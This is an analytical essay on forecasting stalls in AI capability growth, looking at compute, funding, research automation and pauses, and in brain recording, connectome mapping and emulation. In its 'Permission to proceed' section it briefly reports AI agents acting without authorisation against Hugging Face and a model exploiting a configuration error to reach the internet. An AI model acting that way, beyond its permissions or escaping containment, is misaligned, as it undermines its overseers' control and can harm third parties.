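People who trust extrapolation can point out that explanations of why progress is about to slow are easy to produce and often wrong. Ge and colleagues had a sensible explanation, but the simple trend still predicted progress on METR's measure better. Extrapolating the trend also requires no knowledge of what happens inside AI companies.

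Ajeya Cotra's forecasts suggest that even well-informed judgment adds little. In January 2026 she extended the 2019–2025 trend to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her forecast to 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up. Her 20th-to-80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) abandoned that forecast in March, after the result for Opus 4.6, and guessed more than 100 hours. The working week reported in November is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the year was not yet over and METR had changed its tasks.

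Extrapolating a trend gives the right forecast in most years, but it can't warn of a stall. A slowdown toward a ceiling hardly shows at first, and an abrupt stall may not bend the curve at all beforehand. Processor clock speeds were still climbing fast when Pat Gelsinger gave his warning in 2001, which he based on the heat that chips would give off, not on the clock-speed trend.

Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, the future of AI depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives, and they say that can only be judged from knowledge of the field.

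Forecasts for the next year or two should mostly follow the trend, but include some chance of a stall based on how often other technologies have stalled. Forecasters should adjust that chance mainly for causes they can measure in advance, as they could with heat in processors and can with spending or training compute. The claim that a technique must soon reach its limit deserves less weight unless someone can say how close that limit is.

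Even the causes of recent AI progress are in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributes most of it to AI systems helping with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to settle.

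## What could stop the growth of AI capabilities

If the curve gives no warning of a stall, forecasters have to look at what the growth depends on. For AI that means money, chips, electricity, data, research effort and permission to proceed. The case for worrying about them is an argument by analogy:

1. Many technologies improved steadily for years and then stalled.
2. AI's progress depends on inputs that could run short in the same way.
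3. Forecasts that extend AI's trend should therefore allow for a stall.

The conclusion is only that forecasters should give a stall some probability. The first premise is secure, so the argument depends on the second. Some past cases are poor matches for AI. The land speed record stopped rising partly because hardly anyone needed a faster car, whereas the revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year. Fusion is a closer match, because each advance in tokamaks required a bigger and more expensive machine.

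### Why slower compute growth would slow AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. What happens to METR's time horizon if this growth slows? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon $Y$ depends only on the product of training compute $C$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$:

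$$Y = F(AC)$$

Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with less compute, so doubling $A$ is worth as much as doubling $C$. The second assumption concerns how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

This is the model Bloom and colleagues applied to transistors, except that $E$ stands for the compute spent on experiments instead of the number of researchers. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, which grows at a rate $g_{\text{compute}}$, the time horizon grows at the rate

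$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, which is close to what happened at OpenAI between 2018 and 2025.

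The forecast works only if $\gamma$ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates up to 2025. If $\gamma$ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

They checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly at all in algorithms. If $\gamma$ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for the larger Llama models, whose training data had not grown with their size. But the time horizons levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the test covered only two families. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it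 decisive.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. It has compute growing at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and 80% reliability would come seven years later than on the old trend. Progress that would have taken about a year after 2028 would take about five, which would probably count as a stall.

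A slowdown delays harder goals more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, a goal that was one year away is now four years away, a delay of three years, and a goal that was two years away is delayed by six. The 80% time horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon, so it is delayed more.

### What the acceleration since 2024 does to the model

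The time horizon has grown faster recently. It doubled about every seven months up to 2025, and the latest reports put the doubling time at 3.6 months. If the ratio of its growth rate to that of training compute had stayed the same, compute would have had to grow about fifteenfold a year instead of four- or fivefold. Few companies have disclosed training compute since 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows only 3.3-fold a year.

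The model therefore has to change. Each increase in compute may now extend the time horizon more than it used to, in which case slower compute growth would still reduce the horizon's growth proportionally, but from a higher starting rate. Or progress may depend more on something the model leaves out, such as AI systems' own contribution to research, in which case slower compute growth would slow progress less. The published data are not sufficient to determine which explanation is correct.

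The acceleration also makes the forecast's dates look too late. If GPT-6 Astra can already handle tasks that take a working week, as reported in November, month-long tasks are two doublings away. AI would reach them in mid-2027 at the recent pace or in early 2028 at the old one, before or around the time OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow. Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version in which $\gamma$ shrinks as compute grows, as the levelling off in their test might suggest. That version delayed week-long tasks by seven years, so it already looks wrong. Their reasoning about delay still applies to any goals not yet reached when compute growth slows.

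### Money, chips and electricity

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. They estimated how long a company must wait between planning an investment and using the result.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
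| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch expects investors to fund the expansion of AI step by step rather than all at once, because nobody knows what the returns will be. They would pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

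Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch expects longer waits to delay it until around 2035.

The delay adds up to five years over less than two tenfold increases because the extra wait applies to every round of investment. If a round multiplies compute by 2.2 and used to take a year, getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds. The extra wait rises from nothing in the first round to almost two years in the last, averaging just over eleven months, for a total of about five years. Compute would stall gradually rather than abruptly, since the growth rate halves only after four or five years, when compute has grown tenfold and a round takes two years instead of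 one.

The delay depends heavily on Epoch's rough estimate of the wait. Elsewhere, the same essay gives a wait of eight months for each tenfold increase, or possibly only four. By the same arithmetic, the trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed by about three years with the first figure and a year and a half with the second. Waits can also shrink. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though projects of that size typically take a year or two.

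So far investors have been less cautious than Epoch expected. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. That is more than five times the value of all OpenAI's compute in 2025, though Anthropic won't spend all of it on chips. The 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI chips shows no sign of a slowdown either.

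Yet the spending trend can't last more than another decade or so. A trillion dollars is a little under 1% of the world's yearly output. If the value of a company's compute reached a trillion dollars and kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would exceed the world's entire yearly output about six years later. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Only AI that made the whole economy grow much faster could delay this for long. Once spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve.

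Physical shortages could limit growth sooner. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, produced between one and two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. A single $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions, and new factories take years to build. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the amount of computing a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, but the recent jump in memory prices makes that assumption look optimistic.

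Electricity takes longer to secure than chips. The largest planned data centres need more than a gigawatt, and big American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion. That is about what Anthropic raised in a day, and some of the centres may be built elsewhere, so local opposition has probably delayed the growth of compute more than it has reduced it.

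### Data and research effort

Cunningham and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether AI will run short of data. Some researchers find that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, which would mean data need not become a bottleneck. Others think most of what looks like algorithmic progress is progress in data. Removing bad text from a training set helps only once, but the tasks companies use to train models after the initial training on text look easier to expand, especially if AI systems can design them. Hardly any public figures exist on what companies spend on data, so outsiders would find it hard to notice a shortage.

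AI progress looks most vulnerable to a slowdown in the growth of research effort. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that total research effort, including compute for experiments, roughly tripled each year. Under the Bloom model, if that effort stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in about eleven months, compared with 15 years for progress in transistors.

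If AI research budgets suddenly stopped growing, progress would stall abruptly, even if companies kept all their staff and chips working. Few of the technologies in earlier sections depended on inputs that grew nearly as fast as these budgets. A financial crisis or a collapse in investors' confidence could stop the growth, since AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money. Long waits for data centres would slow progress much more gradually.

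Compute seems to matter more than the number of researchers. In Whitfill and colleagues' original model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 50%. When they added researchers to the model, it still cut that growth by about 45%, even with the number of researchers growing 1.6-fold a year.

### AI that does AI research

Unlike tractors, AI systems already do part of the work of improving their own technology. If they do enough of it, progress could continue after growth in staff and budgets has slowed.

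This has grown quickly at Anthropic, by the company's own figures. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. In tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

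OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart described by the software developer Simon Willison shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest part of the rise, in late July, came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

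Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI or how much code it writes, rather than progress. METR tested progress more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised code and up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Finding improvements that dozens of people have missed is harder than most research, so the test may understate what AI adds elsewhere, but it suggests that returns diminish quickly on a well-studied problem.

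How much would AI have to contribute for progress to sustain itself? Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even though the number of researchers, the amount of compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. More capable AI raises research effort, more effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable AI. The process sustains itself if

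$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $c$ is the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1. In Epoch's data, $c$ is about 6.5. Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

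They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. By then the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and in METR's own survey, technical workers reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

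But the gain was probably not spread evenly. If all of it had come with the last nine points, each would have added about 15%, right at the threshold. The estimate is therefore better evidence about the average since early 2025 than about late 2026. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is compatible with the compute forecast Whitfill also worked on, which explicitly assumes that AI research does not become self-sustaining.

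Even below the threshold, feedback from automated research speeds up progress. At 9% a point, an advance worth one point improves research enough to add another 0.56, which adds another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Extra compute therefore brings more than twice the benefit it would without the feedback, and a slowdown in compute growth reduces progress by more than twice as much. Until the feedback passes the threshold, progress still depends on the same inputs.

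The acceleration may never pass the threshold, or may not stay above it for long. AI systems doing research need compute for experiments just as human researchers do, so a shortage of chips could hold back both. The acceleration might also be limited to things AI can easily check, such as the speed of a training run, and not extend to judgement or to learning in unfamiliar surroundings. A measure based on coding tasks could then rise quickly while a broader one stalled.

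### Permission to proceed

In 2026 AI companies began to slow themselves down. In July, OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation against Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then halted one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives a second reason for slowing down, early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research".

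*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

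These pauses are far too short to count as a stall. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for six weeks leaves it about 23% lower than it would have been, and growth then continues at the old rate. Pauses alone would cause a stall only if they took up more than half of a five-year period. Extra safeguards also slow growth only a little. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored models. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, two months of growth would supply that extra compute.

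Competition limits how long a company will wait. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, so a company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

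A law could hold back all AI developers for longer. Amodei proposes that regulators should be able to block the training of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities, and he wants limits on AI systems that build their successors. Safety rules can stop a trend for decades, as they did with American nuclear power. Forecasting whether legislators will pass similar rules for AI is much harder than forecasting the supply of chips.

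Automated research makes rules that limit AI development more likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their successors without human help might increase the risk of people losing control of them. As AI replaces scarce researchers, a shortage of researchers becomes less likely to stall progress, but the case for stopping it deliberately grows stronger.

### How forecasters allow for a slowdown

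Most published forecasts give a date by which AI will reach some level. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on compute now centre on the 2030s for AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

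The size of these revisions is a reason not to rely on the cautious dates. Forecasters who allowed for slow progress have mostly had to move their estimates to earlier dates. But they did so while money and compute kept growing quickly, so their mistakes are not evidence of what would happen if either ran short.

In August 2025, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave an 8% chance that the growth of effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. AI experts gave it a 20% chance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts all estimate the chance that progress will speed up, but a forecaster interested in stalls would also want to know the chance that the pace will fall by half.

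The median date in a forecast doesn't reflect the risk of a plateau. Suppose a trend would reach a goal in four years, and the risk of a plateau is 4% a year, as in AI Impacts' collection of performance records. The goal then has about an 85% chance of arriving on time, so the median date doesn't change. In the other 15% of cases the delay could be very long, since plateaus in that collection lasted about 27 years on average. The average delay across all cases is about four years. Neither the 4% risk nor the 27-year average applies directly to AI, which improves much faster than those technologies did and depends on inputs that cannot keep growing at their present rate. But anyone planning around AI forecasts needs the late end of the range, because a risk of this size shows up only there.

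## Forecasts for recording, mapping and emulating brains

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a brain works, using measurements of its structure and activity. Nobody has built a complete one, even of a worm. Building one would require recordings of neurons as they fire, a map of the neurons and their connections (a connectome), and a way to turn these data into a working model. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially since the 1950s, but physical limits are now close. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen steeply, although the evidence comes from only three projects. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for turning the data into a working model.

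### Recording more neurons

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and plotted the largest numbers of neurons recorded simultaneously. The numbers grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years, according to Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. Stevenson and Kording extended the trend and expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years.

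That forecast was too cautious. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise in electrode recordings from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand. A tenfold rise in 17 years is one doubling about every five years, which is also the report's estimate for all invasive methods combined.

Stevenson later shortened his estimate to six years. In 2021 the neuroscience blog xcorr argued that progress is still speeding up. A plain exponential fitted to the electrode data gave a doubling time of 4.5 years but missed the early decades. A curve with a rising growth rate fitted better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. For recordings that use light instead of electrodes, the doubling time seemed to be slightly under two years, but the blogger had to fix one setting by hand and warned that new data could change the result a lot.

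Part of this acceleration comes from the blogger's method, which gives extra weight to the largest numbers. Those are mostly recent, so the method produces a shorter doubling time whenever growth has sped up. When Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Some acceleration is therefore probably real, but 3.6 years looks too optimistic. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, his page of new records, still gives about seven years. It also calls the trend five decades old, although its data begin around 1950, so the wording may be out of date.

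### Twenty-three doublings

Electrodes record several thousand neurons at most, so 10,000 is a generous starting point for an extrapolation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the number of doublings in between is

$$\log_2 \frac{86 \times 10^9}{10^4} \approx 23$$

Light microscopes have already recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, which leaves a little over 16 doublings. The table shows how long each would take.

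| Doubling time | Basis | Years from 10,000 neurons | Years from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 170 | 121 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 138 | 98 |
| 5 years | Zanichelli and colleagues | 115 | 82 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, electrodes | 83 | 59 |
| 2 years | xcorr, light | 46 | 33 |

A 20-year plateau adds 20 years to any of these figures, so 170 years becomes 190. Switching from electrodes to light shortens them by more. The hundredfold gain from 10,000 neurons to a million saves 49 years at the 2011 pace and 40 at the six-year pace, enough to offset two such plateaus.

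A forecast this long should probably include more than one plateau. If recording stalled as often as the technologies in AI Impacts' collection, 138 years of progress would be interrupted by about five plateaus on average, and the chance of no plateau would be below 1%. At 27 years each, five plateaus would roughly double the wait.

The advantage of recording with light also depends on the measure. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of readings per second, which they cap at 200. The experiment with a million neurons took two readings a second from each, which gives 2 million readings a second. Electrodes that followed 10,000 neurons at 200 readings a second would produce the same number. On this measure, starting from the light experiment instead of from 10,000 neurons saves no doublings, and 23 remain. The data rate has grown faster than the neuron count,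 though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. At that pace, the 23 doublings would take about 60 years.

In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the report's project lead, gives a rate of 20 readings per neuron per second for a million neurons. But he puts the total at about a million readings a second, which fits one or two per neuron much better than 20.

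### Limits of electrodes

An electrode picks up only nearby neurons, so recording from more of the brain requires inserting more hardware. Each insertion displaces tissue, and the resulting inflammation can weaken the signal. During brain operations, researchers have used Neuropixels, silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, to record up to about 100 human neurons from one insertion. At 100 neurons per needle, recording every neuron in a human brain would take 860 million needles.

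Wiring is another limit. The needles in those operations had 960 contacts but could read only 384 of them at once, because every channel needs its own circuitry. The circuitry also gives off heat inside living tissue. Even if engineers got the power down to a millionth of a watt per neuron, recording 86 billion neurons would release 86 kilowatts in an organ that normally runs on about 20 watts.

Smaller implants would not solve the problem of space. "Neural dust" is a proposed system of tiny free-floating sensors powered and read by ultrasound. Even if each sensor were a cube 50 micrometres across, the smallest size its developers propose, one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would fill almost 11 litres, nine times the volume of the brain. For the dust to take up less than a tenth of the brain's volume, each sensor would have to record a hundred neurons or more. So far, researchers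 have tested the idea in the nerves and muscles of rodents.

### Limits of light

Researchers can use light to record many neurons at once without inserting a needle for each group. They genetically alter the neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. They then film the glow through a window in the skull.

Brain tissue scatters light, however. Ordinary fluorescence microscopes can image to a depth of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopes, which excite the protein with pairs of lower-energy photons that scatter less, reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but their lasers are slower and heat the tissue more. A mouse brain is several millimetres deep, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom.

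The record for the number of neurons recorded by light in a mouse is about a million, already close to the limit of an estimated 800,000 to 1.1 million neurons accessible through a glass window that replaces the top of the skull. If the record kept doubling every two years, it would have to reach all 8.6 million neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, after about six years, and all 70 million neurons in the brain after about twelve. Three-photon microscopes may reach some of the deeper cortex, but nobody has a practical way to image the rest. The record therefore looks likely to stall within the next decade or so.

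Speed is limited too. A single laser beam that visited a million neurons 200 times a second could spend only five nanoseconds on each visit, about as long as a fluorescent molecule takes to emit its light. More beams would help, but they also deliver more heat. The calcium signal is also slow, and even one of the faster calcium-sensing proteins takes about 40 milliseconds to lose half its glow. Some newer proteins respond directly to voltage and can show individual spikes, but they are dim and need strong light that damages cells. In mice, researchers have used them to follow just over 300 neurons at 400 readings a second for about 20 minutes.

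None of this progress carries over to people, because the method requires genetic changes that doctors can't currently make in a human brain. Going from 100 neurons per insertion to the human brain's 86 billion would take almost 30 doublings, or about 178 years at one doubling every six years. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

Being able to record many neurons doesn't guarantee a complete recording of a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, but researchers have never recorded more than about half of them at once. According to Schons, the worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of the cells.

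### The cost of a connectome

Mapping has a great advantage over recording because it is done on a dead brain. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading.

Small error rates compound here, as they do in DNA synthesis. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, passes through 50,000 images per millimetre if the slices are 20 nanometres thick. If the software lost track of the axon once in 50,000 images on average, it would trace only about 37% of one-millimetre axons without a break.

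John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, that of the worm, in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The cost therefore fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. At that pace it would reach $1 around 2060. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months.

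This trend rests on very little data. Zanichelli and colleagues plot estimates for three projects, on the worm, the fruit fly and the zebrafish, along with experts' guesses about current costs. If the true cost of the worm were twice or half their estimate, the projected date for reaching $1 would shift by about five years either way. The slope also combines the effects of better techniques with differences between species. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can draw a precise historical trend for reconstruction, because projects differ in computing power, image quality and what they set out to trace. With so few data points, a stall could begin and end without anyone noticing.

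### From flies to mice

Mapping a brain costs far more per neuron in mammals than in small animals. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours for a mouse neuron, whose branches are longer and more complex. Each mouse neuron also requires imaging 10 to 20 times as much brain tissue. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, ten times the total cost per neuron in small animals.

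He calculates that researchers could map a whole brain for a billion dollars if the total cost per neuron fell to $10 in mice or one cent in people. If that cost started at $1,000 and halved every 5.3 years, it would reach the mouse target in 35 years and the human target in 88.

Automated proofreading could make these dates far too late. PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025, reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. A neuron that took 40 hours to proofread would take about half an hour, roughly as long as a fly neuron takes now.

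The total cost would fall by a smaller factor. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Dividing only the proofreading cost by 84 brings the total to between $280 million and $550 million, or $4 to $8 per neuron, which is below the $10 target. At the old pace such a fall would have taken 25 years or more, so it would count as a sudden leap by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. But imaging would then make up more than half of the total, so even free proofreading could not halve the cost again.

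The 84-fold figure comes from a single preprint and from unusually good images, so it may not hold for other data. If it doesn't, one alternative comes from E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation that gives neurons different combinations of proteins to act as barcodes. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron even when the tissue between them is damaged. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. E11 also expands the tissue with a swelling gel, so that cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes for some of the imaging.

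These alternatives make a long technical stall less likely in mapping than in recording. Partial maps are also useful, whereas a tenth of a fusion reactor such as ITER would not be. Researchers have imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and are now working on volumes ten times as large.

Funding for brain mapping is less secure. The US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million mapping programme in 2023, but a change in its priorities in early 2025 seems to have affected funding for a $33 million project led by Harvard. The technical work appears to be continuing without that support. Scanning a human brain within a decade would also take far more equipment, about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

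### Which steps have a trend

| Step | Measure | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Neurons at once | Seven decades of growth |
| Mapping connections | Cost per neuron | A 165-fold fall, from three projects |
| Proofreading | Hours per neuron | No comparable series |
| Running the model | Neurons simulated | Human scale, with guessed wiring |
| Predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure | None agreed | No trend |
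| Modelling how connections change with experience | None agreed | No trend |

The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of how close it is to emulating a brain. Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they inferred the connections from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation tested computing capacity and did not emulate anyone's brain.

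The hard part of emulating a brain is finding out how each neuron behaves. A connectome shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly one drives another or how each responds to chemical signals. Researchers can estimate these properties by recording the neurons, but in mammals they can't reach most of them. To emulate a mammal's brain, they would have to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape, its connections and the molecules it contains.

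The worm shows why this is difficult. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to switch on individual neurons and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

A model that matches recordings of brain activity doesn't necessarily work the way the brain does, because many different settings of the model can produce the same activity. To narrow down the settings, researchers have to disturb neurons deliberately and watch what happens.

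Learning adds a further problem because brains change their connections over minutes, days and years. The methods that can map every connection in a piece of brain destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to watch the same brain change. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for a short time, but it could not form lasting memories.

These steps have no agreed measure of progress, so forecasters can't extrapolate a rate of improvement or tell whether progress has stalled. The first benchmarks have only just appeared. One of them, ZAPBench, dates from 2025 and tests how well models predict the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The researchers also scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope and expected to finish its connectome in 2026.

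### Optimists and sceptics

Schons, a cautious optimist, found brain emulation absurd when he first came across it in 2023, but changed his mind largely because of advances in mapping. He now expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and that either could cost ten times as much. The first emulations would combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any one person's memories or personality.

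His date for the human brain falls more than a century before the recording trend would reach 86 billion neurons at the six-year pace. The two forecasts are compatible only because he doesn't expect anyone to record a whole human brain. The boldest part of his forecast instead assumes that researchers will learn to predict a brain's activity from its structure. He calls that approach speculative, and there is no trend from which to forecast its progress.

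Optimists have good reasons to be confident about the rest. Mapping faces no known physical barrier, and the price of DNA sequencing shows how quickly costs can fall once new methods compete. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so research effort could grow for decades before it ran short of people. AI may also speed up the work, as it has with proofreading. Schons doubts that it will do the same for the whole process, because software can't eliminate the time needed to prepare and image tissue.

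Sceptics can point out that scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still can't emulate the worm. OpenWorm, an open project that began simulating the animal in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record, so modellers never had the activity data they needed. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives little reason for optimism about mammals, because most of their neurons are also inaccessible.

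The evidence from fruit flies is somewhat better for the optimists. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley built a model from the complete wiring of a fly's 140,000 neurons. When they gave it simulated sugar signals, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly or learn.

A stronger test would be to build a model from the zebrafish data and use it to predict a second fish's neural activity from its connectome alone. If that worked, researchers could repeat the test in larger brains and measure how quickly the predictions improved. If it failed even with molecular data added, cheaper connectomes would do little to bring forward the first emulation of a mammal's brain.
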